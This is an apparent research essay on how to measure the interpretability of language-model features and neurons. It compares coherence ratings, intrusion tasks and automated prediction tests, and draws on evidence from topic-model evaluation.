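Mixing more concepts lowers the score. Bricken and colleagues' neuron responds to four: citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. If the four were equally common, the ideal rater would find the intruder 46% of the time, still more than twice the chance level. The rater would miss the others because most trials would contain several passages that share a concept with no other passage.

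Real raters could do worse than this by missing a grouping, or better by noticing that the intruder's marks fall on arbitrary tokens. They also learn after a few trials that the feature means "weekdays or Korean" and stop being fooled by the lone Korean passage, so someone doing 20 trials on this feature should finish close to 100%.

A score of 75% could also come from a feature with one concept that is hard to see. The wrong answers can help distinguish such a feature from a mixed one. If the feature is mixed, people should make their mistakes on trials where one exemplar differs from the other three, and they should pick that exemplar. Their mistakes should be more scattered if the feature has a single concept that is hard to see.

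### One reference image or eighteen

Borowski and colleagues measured how much better people predict what activates a unit when they see more reference images. In their second experiment, participants saw either one or nine strongly activating images, sometimes with an equal number of images that activated the unit least. People were right 73% of the time (d′ = 0.87) with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% of the time (d′ = 1.90) with nine photographs of each kind.

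The second group also saw the least activating images, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the number of images. Borowski and colleagues tested the conditions in between. Showing more images and adding the least activating ones both tended to help, though not every difference was significant. Three participants said the least activating images were important in their decisions.

Extra images helped less when they were synthetic, raising accuracy from about 65% with one image to 72% with nine of each kind. The same arrangement of synthetic images had given 82% in the first experiment, which used different participants, although the scores for photographs were nearly identical in the two experiments. This ten-point difference between groups is larger than the gain from adding synthetic images, so comparisons between studies that used different numbers of exemplars need some caution.

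The cat-and-car neuron shows how inputs that don't activate a feature can help raters. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires on pool tables, but not on the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. Pool tables count against "cats or cars", and the dobermann counts against "animal faces". That leaves the description Cammarata now favours, a pointed shape. A rater shown only cats and cars could not have ruled out the other two descriptions.

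*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes an essay in which Cammarata says he had looked at the same grid of cats and cars hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing it might be. Showing him more exemplars would probably not have been enough. He now gets unstuck by asking how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns. An instruction like that could easily raise coherence ratings even with the same exemplars. It could also encourage raters to find a common thread where there isn't one, and including a few sets that mix exemplars from unrelated features would help reveal this.

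In topic models, researchers show a topic's most probable words first, so a longer list gives raters more evidence but also includes less probable words. Chang and colleagues used a topic's top five words, and Newman and colleagues used the top ten. The same problem arises with features whenever researchers take exemplars from the top of a ranked list.

### Why strong exemplars flatter a feature

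The formula at the start of this section applies to exemplars picked at random. If researchers show only the strongest activations, raters will miss a second concept that never activates the feature strongly, whether they see four exemplars or 400.

Weak activations are likely to be more mixed because of how they are computed. The SAE in Bricken and colleagues' study measures how far the model's internal state points in a feature's direction, adds an offset, and sets negative results to zero. A state that matches the direction closely gives a high value. There are many more ways to match it slightly, so a low value may come from a faint trace of the same concept or from a different concept whose direction happens to overlap a little.

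Paulo and Belrose measured the effect on people. They divided each feature's activations into deciles, ten groups of equal size ordered from weakest to strongest. Human accuracy was 78% on the highest deciles and 65% across the whole range. A study of the same features that used only strong exemplars would have reported 78%, which would have looked like progress compared with a study that sampled the full range.

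Accuracy in the lowest activation deciles was up to 20 percentage points lower than in the highest, but still clearly above chance, so weak activations carried some meaning. The features that scored best overall stayed above 75% even in their weakest deciles, while other features dropped more sharply. Using strong exemplars therefore raises the scores of mediocre features most, which makes them harder to tell apart from good ones.

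Which activations count as "strong" also depends on whether researchers divide the range into groups with equal numbers of activations, like deciles, or into intervals of equal width. Suppose a feature's activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and reach about 10 at most. The top tenth by count starts at 2.3, while the top tenth of the range starts at 9 and contains only about one activation in 8,000. Raters shown "the strongest tenth" could therefore see very different exemplars depending on the method.

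Cammarata prefers not to standardise the cut-off across neurons, because he thinks researchers should trust each neuron's own activation pattern. He suspects that percentiles are popular because they are easier to think about. Using a different cut-off for each neuron is reasonable for understanding a single neuron, but in a comparison of two kinds of unit it gives the researcher a lot of freedom to make one kind look better.

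### When every slice looks clean

Sampling from the whole range is only a partial solution if each trial uses one slice of it. Paulo and Belrose drew all four exemplars in a trial from the same decile. If the stronger half of a feature's activations were all on weekday names and the weaker half all on Korean text, four exemplars from any one decile would always match, and a perfect rater would score 100% in every decile. If the four exemplars were drawn at random from the whole range, the same rater would score 75%.

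Features like this may not be rare. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined neurons in several kinds of language model and found that different concepts tended to activate a neuron at different strengths, with little overlap between the ranges. Even neurons that responded strongly to one concept also responded to others. If SAE features behave the same way, a score averaged over slices could be high for a feature that means one thing when it fires strongly and something else when it fires weakly.

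The scoring in Bricken and colleagues' study guards against this because the rater judged each interval against one interpretation of the whole unit. An interval full of Korean text would lose points for not fitting the interpretation "weekdays", even though it was coherent on its own.

Paulo and Belrose looked for such changes in meaning with a different kind of intruder. All five passages in a trial activated the same feature, but one came from a different decile than the other four. They gave this version to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than to people.

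If a feature responded to one concept that was either present or absent, strong and weak passages would look alike and the model would identify the intruder about 20% of the time. If the feature tracked a matter of degree, such as how angry a text is, the model should find intruders from distant deciles more easily than from neighbouring ones. It should also find a weak passage among strong ones about as often as a strong passage among weak ones.

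The results matched neither pattern. The model did best when the exemplars came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, finding the intruder 51% of the time. When the exemplars were weak, it almost never beat chance, and it found a strong intruder among them only about 13% of the time.

A score below chance means the model systematically chose one of the weak passages instead. One likely reason is that the strong passage was the clearest example of whatever the passages had in common, while the weak ones were more varied, so one of them seemed not to belong. This fits the idea that features lose focus as their activations weaken. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. The test can't distinguish a feature that fades into related topics, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does with other bridges, from one that switches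 to an unrelated concept, because a weak intruder would stand out in both cases.

Another approach is to sort activations by meaning before choosing what to show. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) break a neuron's activations into simple components of meaning, group these into clusters, and revise each cluster's description after checking it against the neuron's activations. They found mixtures of meanings that single-round explanation methods had missed, and their descriptions tracked the activations more closely.

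If a rater sees one exemplar from each cluster, a concept that makes up 10% of the examples will appear every time rather than 34% of the time, provided the clustering finds it. But the exemplars would then misrepresent how common each concept is. A rater who sees one weekday passage and one Korean passage can't tell an even split from a 99-to-1 mixture, so the rater should also see the cluster sizes.

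### A different collection of texts

Exemplars can only show concepts that appear in the collection of texts they are drawn from. Imagine a feature that fires on a capital letter followed by more letters and a digit. Its exemplars would include NF3 (nitrogen trifluoride) in a collection of chemistry papers and Nf3 (a knight move) in an archive of chess games. Raters would find the feature highly coherent with either set, but the name they gave it would depend on which set they saw.

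Researchers call this kind of mistake an interpretability illusion, after *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues about an early language model. Shone and Dunlap cite the paper for the finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset, and they list this finding among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

Extra exemplars from the same collection don't solve the problem. If chess causes 1% of the feature's activations in a general collection, 20 random exemplars have an 18% chance of including a chess move. In the chemistry papers, the chance is zero no matter how many exemplars are shown. Forced-choice tasks have the same weakness, because researchers usually take the test inputs from the same collection as the exemplars. A person who thinks the feature means "chemical formulas" would do well on new chemistry passages. Researchers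 would need test inputs from a different collection to catch the mistake.

A broader set of exemplars can also make a single concept look like several. In another passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses written in base64 and on some Bengali. The mixture seemed arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and the Bengali fit too. Raters who couldn't decode base64 or read Bengali would have scored this neuron higher if they had seen only English text, and that score would have been fairer.

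### Positive and negative activations

Several studies from late 2026 argue that neurons look much cleaner when researchers choose and group exemplars differently, for example by separating positive activations from negative ones.

Neurons in many recent language models have a gate. Their activation is the product of two numbers that the neuron computes from the same input:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

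Here g is the gate value and u is the second number. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative numbers close to zero. When g is large and positive, the gate is open and the activation has the same sign as u, so a neuron can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations. The neuron writes to the rest of the model by adding its activation times a fixed list of numbers, w, so a negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one.

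Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that g and u can each be positive or negative, and that the four resulting combinations have quite different functions in some neurons. Researchers who rank exemplars by absolute activation mix inputs that have opposite effects on the model, while those who show only positive activations leave out half of what the neuron may do.

Shone and Dunlap found that the neuron that adds the name "John" has a gate that opens only for negative activations, so it adds "John" by subtracting w. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

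However, mixed signs can't explain why neurons did so badly in 2023, when their median score was 0. The small model that Bricken and colleagues studied used ReLU neurons, which output either zero or a positive number.

Counting each pole separately also changes what a percentage means. If a neuron responds to weekdays when it is positive and to Korean when it is negative, a rater who sees both sets together would call it polysemantic, but it counts as two successes when the poles are rated separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If clean poles were spread at random across neurons, 81% of neurons would have two of them, and some of those neurons would still have two unrelated functions. Counting by pole is fair if the model uses the two directions separately, but the result isn't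 comparable with a percentage of whole neurons.

### How the judges decided that neurons were clean

Cammarata's figures come from what he calls preliminary audits. Two of his examples show why the threshold for weak activations matters. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to him, and a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. In his experience, including more weak activations mostly adds related things. When he looked more closely at a few small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. That standard is more lenient than requiring one main function, because a neuron with three related functions would pass.

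In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. Both results concern neurons in the same model, so the difference must come from the tools, the standard for counting a neuron as interpreted, or both.

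The 1.7% figure was the most generous measure from an automated system that had to produce explanations on its own, while the 70% figure reflects the judgement of an experienced researcher who had AI tools and his own view of what counts as one meaning. thezvi warns that the better-known jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison either, since it also involves a change of model. Researchers could test how much the tools contributed by having blind raters predict new activations from the 2023 explanations and from the new ones for the same 500 neurons.

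Tigges and colleagues traced how other neurons cause a neuron to fire and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped its activations by function. Most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the rest. They treated the similarity of the activating texts as secondary, so a neuron can count as having one function even if raters would find its exemplars incoherent.

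They also provide the best argument for judging a unit by its strong activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If weak activations hardly affect what the model does, raters lose little information by not seeing them.

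Whether this justifies showing only strong exemplars depends on the purpose. The 2.9% rise is an average over a lot of text, and it could be concentrated in a few important situations. Neel Nanda worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. Someone who wants to know a neuron's main function can reasonably leave out weak activations, but someone who wants to use it as a detector can't, because activations on steam engines would cause false alarms even if they barely change the model's output.

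*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the apparent disagreement comes from using one word for several criteria. "Monosemantic" can mean that a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit may meet one criterion and fail another. Coherence ratings measure only the first, whereas Tigges and colleagues emphasise the causal role and Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the output. High scores on their measures don't mean that the median neuron of 2023 should have scored above 0 on a rubric based largely on exemplars.

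### How much text to show

Researchers also have to decide how much of each passage to show. Paulo and Belrose show 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen English words. Raters can miss the concept if the passage is short, or see a concept that isn't there if it is long.

The first fires on ordinary words, but only in obituaries. With four words on each side of the mark, its exemplars might be:

1. 1962 the family moved **to** Ohio, where she taught
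2. was a keen gardener **and** sang in the choir
3. worked as a nurse **until** her retirement in 1998

A rater could reasonably describe this as "small words in life stories" and not know why the feature doesn't fire on other biographies. Another ten words on either side would probably include a phrase like "died peacefully" or "is survived by". The short window lowers the feature's specificity score and makes two-alternative questions hard if the wrong option comes from an ordinary biography.

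The second feature fires on the word "whereas" in any kind of text. Suppose 70% of the uses in the collection are in legal documents. The chance that four random exemplars are all legal is

0.7⁴ = 24%

With a 32-token window, the rater in those cases reads four legal passages and may conclude that the feature is about law, or about "whereas" in legal documents. With four words on either side, the rater sees less legal language and the repeated word stands out. Showing ten exemplars would also help, since the chance that all ten are legal is under 3%.

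In an odd-one-out task, the false theme can help or hurt. If all four exemplars are legal and the intruder is a recipe, a rater who thinks the feature is about law gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Exactly three of the four exemplars are legal 41% of the time. If the fourth comes from a football report, for example, that rater sees two passages that don't belong and has to guess. A rater who attends to the marks gets both trials right.

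Most current language models process text from left to right, so a feature's activation on the marked token can depend only on that token and the text before it. A rater who finds the common theme in the later text has not found what made the feature fire. The later text can still reveal what the feature is for, because the model is trained to predict it.

Cammarata reports that an automated tool attributed some unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron. Inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, but the tool missed this because it used only the text before the activation. Excerpts that ended at the marked token would mislead human raters in the same way, making the neuron seem less coherent than it is.

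The surrounding text seems to give little indication of how strongly a feature fires. Paulo and Belrose also tested whether their small embedding model, which probably ignored the marks, could tell apart passages from different deciles of the same feature. Its AUROC was close to chance (0.5) even for deciles that were far apart, except for the highest decile, where it was between 0.64 and 0.70. They suspect that the context is similar at every strength and that the activating tokens carry much of the information about strength. A larger model might have found more differences, and the test didn't measure how much context a person needs to work out what the feature responds to.

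The effects of window length in the two invented examples are predictions, not measurements. A team could easily test them by cutting the same exemplars to nine tokens and to 32 and showing each version to different raters. If the predictions are right, features like the obituary one should score higher with the longer version, and features like the "whereas" one should get more accurate descriptions with the shorter version. The shorter version may not raise the "whereas" feature's coherence ratings, because four passages of legal prose also look coherent to raters.

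## Whether ratings predict performance on objective tasks

People can give a coherence rating after one look at a feature, but an odd-one-out or two-alternative score takes many trials. Ratings could replace these scores if people were also better at predicting the behaviour of the features they rate highly. The most direct evidence comes from topic models, because researchers have collected both kinds of score for the same topics.

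### Both scores for the same topics

Lau and colleagues started with the word-intrusion answers that Chang and colleagues had collected for 900 topics from news articles and 900 from Wikipedia. They removed the intruders and asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the remaining words on a three-point scale. People therefore judged almost the same words in both tasks. The topics came from nine topic models per collection (three kinds of model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics), so the team could compare the scores at two levels:

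| Correlation between ratings and intrusion | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| Nine model averages | 0.900 | 0.915 |
| Single topics | 0.665 | 0.641 |

The two formats ranked whole models almost identically but agreed only moderately about single topics. Averaging over 50 or more topics cancels most of the quirks of each topic, such as a stray word or an unlucky choice of intruder word, and leaves the differences between models.

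If both scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.65 across topics means that the higher-rated of two randomly chosen topics also has the higher intrusion score roughly 73% of the time. For two models and a correlation of 0.9, the figure is roughly 86%. Ratings are therefore a much better guide to which model is more interpretable than to which topic is.

The model-level figures are also less certain, because each is based on only nine points. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.900 correlation is about 0.59 to 0.98, and even that is calculated as if the nine models were independent, when they are three variants each of three kinds.

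Lau and colleagues looked at topics on which the two scores disagreed. Some had high ratings and low intrusion scores because one of their own words fitted loosely. In the set "business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder", people tended to pick "loch". With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, this topic got 0.94 for coherence and 0.25 for intrusion. A stray word hardly affects the rating, but people can mistake it for the intruder. In other topics, the intruder happened to fit, as "village" did among words about census populations.

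People can also find the intruder in a topic with low coherence, because one word can stand out even when the others have little in common. Everyone found the intruder in "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", yet the topic scored only 0.14 for coherence. The intruder was presumably "unionist", the only word tied to a specific subject.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

A correlation of 0.65 does not prove that the two formats measure different things. Suppose they measured exactly the same thing, but each score contained some random error. The correlation would still be below 1, because the errors would not match. The standard correction for this effect, known as attenuation, starts from the formula

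observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of intrusion scores)

Reliability here means the correlation we would expect between one group's scores and those of a second group of the same size, scoring the same topics in the same format. We can estimate both reliabilities from figures published by Lau and colleagues.

For intrusion, they collected extra answers on 300 topics from each collection, bringing the total to about 20 per topic. They randomly split these into halves of about ten, and the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.735 for Wikipedia. The scores in the main comparison came from eight people, so their reliability was slightly lower, at about 0.69.

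For ratings, the team compared each person's rating with the average of everyone else's and found a correlation of 0.624. This is lower than the reliability of an average rating, because one side of the comparison is a single person's opinion. Working backwards from it gives a reliability of about 0.45 for one rating. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, where ρ is the reliability of one:

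kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 8.4 ratings per topic, this comes to 0.87. The estimated true correlation for Wikipedia is therefore

0.665 / √(0.87 × 0.69) = 0.86

The same steps give 0.80 for the news topics. Noise explains a good part of the gap between 0.65 and 1, but probably not all of it. These estimates are rough because they assume that errors in one format are unrelated to errors in the other.

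The estimated true correlation depends heavily on the choice of reliability figure. Using 0.624 as the reliability of the average rating would give a correlation of 1.01, which is impossible and would make the formats wrongly appear interchangeable.

The formula also implies that small feature studies can understate the correlation. If the true correlation were 0.86, but each feature had only one rating, with a reliability of 0.45, and an intrusion score as noisy as the one above, the observed correlation would be about 0.48. A researcher could easily conclude from this that ratings and performance are barely related.

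### When the formats pick different winners

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) compared the formats using newer topic models. Researchers mostly judged these models by NPMI, an automated coherence score that is high when a topic's words often occur close together in a reference collection. None of the 40 papers on neural topic models that the team surveyed had systematically tested the topics on people.

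The team chose three models. G-LDA is a classical statistical model, while D-VAE and ETM use neural networks. The team tried 164 settings for each model and kept the one with the best NPMI. It trained each model separately on about 28,500 Wikipedia articles and on 273,000 New York Times articles, with 50 topics each time.

At least 15 crowdworkers judged each topic in each format. In the rating task, they saw the topic's top ten words in order and chose "not very related", "somewhat related" or "very related". In the intrusion task, they saw five words drawn from those ten, plus an intruder. Workers in both tasks also said whether they knew most of the words. The rating task included 16 synthetic topics made of random words to help calibrate the scores and screen out careless workers. The workers gave these topics poor ratings.

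D-VAE did better on the intrusion task, but G-LDA got better ratings. The differences were small, with average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3 and average intrusion accuracy between 70% and 80%. On NPMI, though, D-VAE scored clearly higher than both other models.

This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.9 in the earlier study, where the models differed widely in quality and Chang and colleagues had already found one kind clearly worse than the others on intrusion tasks. When models are close in quality, as these three were, a small systematic difference between the formats can determine which model ranks first. Comparisons between two recent SAE designs are more like comparisons between these close models.

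Workers were less familiar with the words in D-VAE's topics, which tend to be narrow and specialised. They knew most of the words only 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for G-LDA and ETM. One D-VAE topic was about fungi and included "basidia" and "hyphae". People who knew the words rated it 2.6 on average, compared with 2.1 among those who didn't. When Hoyle and colleagues dropped answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's scores rose substantially in both formats.

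Large SAE dictionaries could have a similar problem, because human raters might mark down their rarely firing features for being obscure, even if a specialist would find them clear. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 9B. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 10% of the smaller dictionary's features fired fewer than 200 times, compared with 30% of the larger one's. They suggest that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to its training data.

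### Obituaries and earnings reports

Hoyle and colleagues list the topics on which human judgements and NPMI disagreed most. Four of these had high NPMI scores but did poorly with people in at least one format:

| Some of the topic's words | Subject | Rating (1 to 3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | Company finances | 1.60 | 77% |
| waterline, conning, turrets, boilers | Ships | 1.93 | 65% |
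| bedroom, bath, taxes, listed, broker | Property listings | 2.00 | 23% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, esteemed, board of directors | Obituaries | 2.60 | 23% |

Guessing would find the intruder 17% of the time. The obituary topic ranks first of the four on ratings but ties for last on intrusion, while the financial topic ranks last on ratings and first on intrusion. We can't tell from these extreme cases how often such reversals happen, but they suggest why they happen.

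The financial words are abbreviations from stock-market reports. Someone who doesn't know that "otc" means "over the counter" can't easily say what the list is about and will probably give it a low rating. The same person can see that the words are all clipped jargon, so an ordinary word would stand out. The survey included an option for people who didn't know most of the words but could still answer confidently. A high intrusion score can therefore come from noticing a surface pattern. Someone who has never heard of base64 could still find the one English sentence among four strings of letters and digits.

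The property words have the opposite problem. "Bedroom" and "taxes" are familiar words, but they have little to do with each other outside property listings. The theme comes from the collection of texts, so a worker who doesn't think of listings will see several words that could be the intruder.

The obituary topic shows how much the instructions matter. The rating guidelines suggested asking "what is this group of words about?" and said that the words were probably related if the answer came easily, as it would for most people given "condolences, mourns, heartfelt". The guidelines also told workers to choose "very related" if *most* of the words were clearly related, and gave the example of a list about art that included "fossils". A worker following these guidelines should overlook "board of directors" in the obituary list. In the intrusion task, the same phrase looks like the intruder,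 and many workers may well have picked it.

The two tasks also showed different words, which adds an element of luck. Suppose two of a topic's ten words fit badly and look even odder than the intruder. The rating guidelines would still allow "very related". The intrusion question uses five of the ten words, so the chance that it leaves out both bad ones is

(5/10) × (4/9) = 22%

If workers always pick a bad word when they see one, the expected accuracy for this topic is 22%, close to guessing. With a different draw of five words, the same topic could score 100%. Lau and colleagues had people rate nearly the same words as in the intrusion task, so differences between the word lists can't explain much of the disagreement in their study.

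The unfamiliar words may have affected ratings more than intrusion scores. With NPMI computed from Wikipedia and topics from both collections combined, excluding people who didn't know the words raised NPMI's correlation with ratings from 0.44 to 0.54, but its correlation with intrusion scores only from 0.40 to 0.45. This is weak evidence because NPMI is an imperfect standard, but it fits the result for the financial topic.

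### One task that gives both scores

Lim and Lauw (2024), in *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations*, designed a task in which both scores come from the same answer by the same person about the same words, so differences in the workers or the word lists could not cause the scores to disagree. For each list of ten words, participants' answers showed which of the 45 possible pairs belonged together. A large group of connected words suggests a coherent list, and a word connected to nothing is an outlier. Forty people in eight groups judged 100 lists each.

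The answers still depended on who gave them. In one of the eight groups, judgements correlated weakly or not at all with automated coherence scores. Groups that reported better English also tended to agree more among themselves. How well people know the language can therefore change how coherent a list seems and which word looks like the outlier.

Researchers could adapt this design to features by asking people to sort exemplars into piles. One pile would suggest a single concept, and two large piles would suggest two. Finding two large piles would be particularly useful, because a feature that responds equally to two concepts can score well on an odd-one-out task and still get a low coherence rating.

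*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau et al., 2026) uses a task that tests for mixtures more directly. People see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. In half the trials, the words are the top eight from one topic, and in the other half, they are the top four from each of two similar topics. The team wanted to know how distinct a model's topics were, but the task could also be applied to features. If people often said "two" when all the exemplars came from one feature, that feature would probably be polysemantic or have a theme that they couldn't see.

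Philosophy students in the study also did a word intrusion task on topics from philosophy of science journals. Intrusion scores and automated coherence sometimes disagreed, and Prouteau and colleagues found that the similarity between the intruder and the topic's own words needed more attention in a specialised collection. They didn't collect ratings, so we can't tell whether ratings would have agreed with either score.

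### Prediction tasks for network features

Automated tests usually have a language model predict, from a written explanation, where a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues compare several such tests. Three of them are:

- Simulation: the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.
- Detection: the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature.
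- Fuzzing: the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on tokens that activate the feature.

Detection and fuzzing use yes-or-no answers instead of a choice between options, but every answer is still right or wrong. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, guessing gives a score of 50%. For explanations of more than 500 Gemma features, the median score was about 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection. Randomly assigned explanations scored 51% on both.

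Fuzzing, detection and simulation catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature activates on "the" in mathematical prose, but its explanation is just "the word *the*". A judge with this explanation may do well on fuzzing, because it can reject marks on other words, but it will do badly on detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the". One real feature, explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The explanation was specific about the tokens but vague about the context. Another, explained as web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because in simulation the judge had to work out which parts of the address activated the feature.

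Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 of the explanations fitted passages of text. The four-point scale ran from "not related to the text" to an explanation that describes the activation of the tokens. Each explanation got an average rating over at least five passages. This table shows rank correlations between the ratings and the tests, and among the tests themselves:

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
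|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (81 explanations) | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing (800 explanations) | | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Detection (800 explanations) | | | 0.44 |

The human ratings agreed with detection and simulation better than those two tests agreed with each other. The comparison is rough because the samples differ in size and content, but it shows that a correlation of about 0.6 is not unusually low, since two tests with right answers can disagree just as much. The ratings may have matched fuzzing best because the top of the scale mentions tokens, which fuzzing tests. But with only 81 explanations, the difference between 0.69 and 0.59 could also be chance.

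This study is close to the comparison that researchers have made for topics, but people rated how well an explanation fitted the text rather than how coherent the exemplars were, and language models did the prediction tasks. The results therefore show that people can recognise explanations that help a model make predictions, but not whether people who find a feature's exemplars coherent can predict what else will activate it.

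A rubric that gives points for both a feature's inputs and its effects on the model's output, like the 14-point one, may correlate weakly with fuzzing even if raters make no mistakes. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. It scored 0.6 on detection. They also scored explanations of features' effects by changing a feature while the model wrote, then measuring how much more likely the explanation became given the resulting text. Features with higher fuzzing scores tended to have slightly lower scores on this test.

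### Why averages for groups are not enough

SAE features scored higher than neurons on the rubric used by Bricken and colleagues and on two automated tests. In one, the language model Claude wrote an explanation from exemplars and used it to predict activations on 540 new tokens per feature. Its predictions followed the true activations more closely for features than for neurons. On the other, the test of output tokens, average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons.

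All three results favour features, which makes it unlikely that the rubric gap came only from one rater's taste. But they don't show that a feature with a rubric score of 13 is easier to predict than one with a score of 11. This invented example has the same average accuracies, 74% and 58%:

| | Rubric scores | Prediction accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Four SAE features | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 78%, 76%, 72%, 70% |
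| Four neurons | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 62%, 59%, 57%, 54% |

Across all eight units, the correlation between rubric score and accuracy is 0.85, but among SAE features alone or neurons alone, it is about −0.99. The rubric can therefore be trusted for choosing between SAE features and neurons, but using it to pick the most predictable SAE features would select the least predictable ones.

Real data are unlikely to be this extreme, but it is quite plausible that ratings separate the groups well and reflect little of the differences within them. Researchers would need to publish the correlation within each group to show whether this happens. The single-topic correlations from Lau and colleagues also combine topics from different models, so differences between models may account for some of the 0.65.

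### Confidence and a sense of understanding

Borowski and colleagues collected two kinds of subjective judgement in their study of image models. Participants gave a confidence level with every choice, and they used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate how intuitive they found a unit's synthetic images as an explanation of the photographs that activated it.

Confidence and accuracy changed together, since both were higher with natural reference images than with synthetic ones. This is again a comparison of group averages, but there is a theoretical reason to expect confidence to predict accuracy on single trials. In signal detection theory, a person chooses the image with more evidence, and the size of the difference can also determine how confident they feel. For someone with a d′ of 1.29, which corresponds to 82% correct, the chance of being right is

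1 / (1 + e^(−1.29x))

where x is the difference in evidence between the two images. This gives 66% for a difference of 0.5 and 93% for a difference of 2. A coherence rating doesn't have this advantage. The rater gives it before seeing the new inputs, so it can't reflect how hard a particular choice will be.

People can apparently make good use of images that they don't find intuitive. Intuitiveness ratings for three units varied greatly between participants and were roughly neutral on average, even though the units came from a set that earlier researchers had chosen for being easy to interpret. Yet people scored well above chance with synthetic images of other units. In the second experiment, participants rated the same three units again after finishing the task, and the average rose significantly for only one of them. Borowski and colleagues also admit that they were often surprised when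 participants chose the right image, and that they didn't know how the participants had done it.

These results can't show whether the more intuitive units were also more predictable, because the team used different units for the slider and the main task. A 2020 study by Hase and Bansal, which Borowski and colleagues cite, tested explanations of models' decisions on text and tables. People's ratings of how helpful the explanations were did not predict how well they could anticipate the model's behaviour. Explaining a decision differs from explaining a feature, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a feeling of understanding leads to good predictions.

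### Two ways to read the correlations

One interpretation is that ratings are a very noisy measure of how predictable a feature is. The corrected correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for topics support this, as does the finding that ratings of explanations agree with objective tests about as well as the tests agree with each other. If this is right, the solution is to collect more ratings and average them.

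The other possibility is that ratings measure something else that usually goes along with predictability. The best candidate is how easily raters can name what the exemplars have in common. Both Newman's guidelines and those of Hoyle and colleagues encouraged raters to consider whether they could label or describe the words, so the researchers were partly asking about ease of naming. Ease of naming also explains the results for the obituary and financial topics better than noise does, since fifteen more raters who had never seen "otc" would probably have given the financial topic another low score.

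The evidence from topics fits a mixture of the two. Ratings seem to measure mostly the same thing as intrusion scores, but the differences are not random, because familiar subjects and lists with one or two stray words do better on ratings. Ratings and intrusion scores could differ more for network features. A feature can respond to two unrelated concepts, fire on patterns that have no everyday name, or depend on a detail of grammar that raters overlook. Each of these could lower the feature's coherence rating without making it equally hard to predict.

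Researchers could separate the two interpretations by showing the same exemplars to three groups of people. The first group would rate each feature's coherence, the second would name the feature, and the third would predict which new inputs activate it. Researchers could measure how easy a feature is to name by how often the second group's names agreed. If ratings still predicted the third group's accuracy among features that were equally easy to name, they would contain information about predictability that the names don't. If they didn't, even after researchers corrected for noise, asking people for a name would be as informative as asking for a rating.

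## How many judgements each format needs, and whether language models can supply them

A person who finds the intruder in 10 of 15 trials scores 67%, but could easily score 50% or 80% on another 15 trials for the same feature. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error of a proportion:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of trials. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either way. At 65% accuracy, the margins are:

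| Trials | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points |
| 15 | ±24 points |
| 30 | ±17 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 350 | ±5 points |

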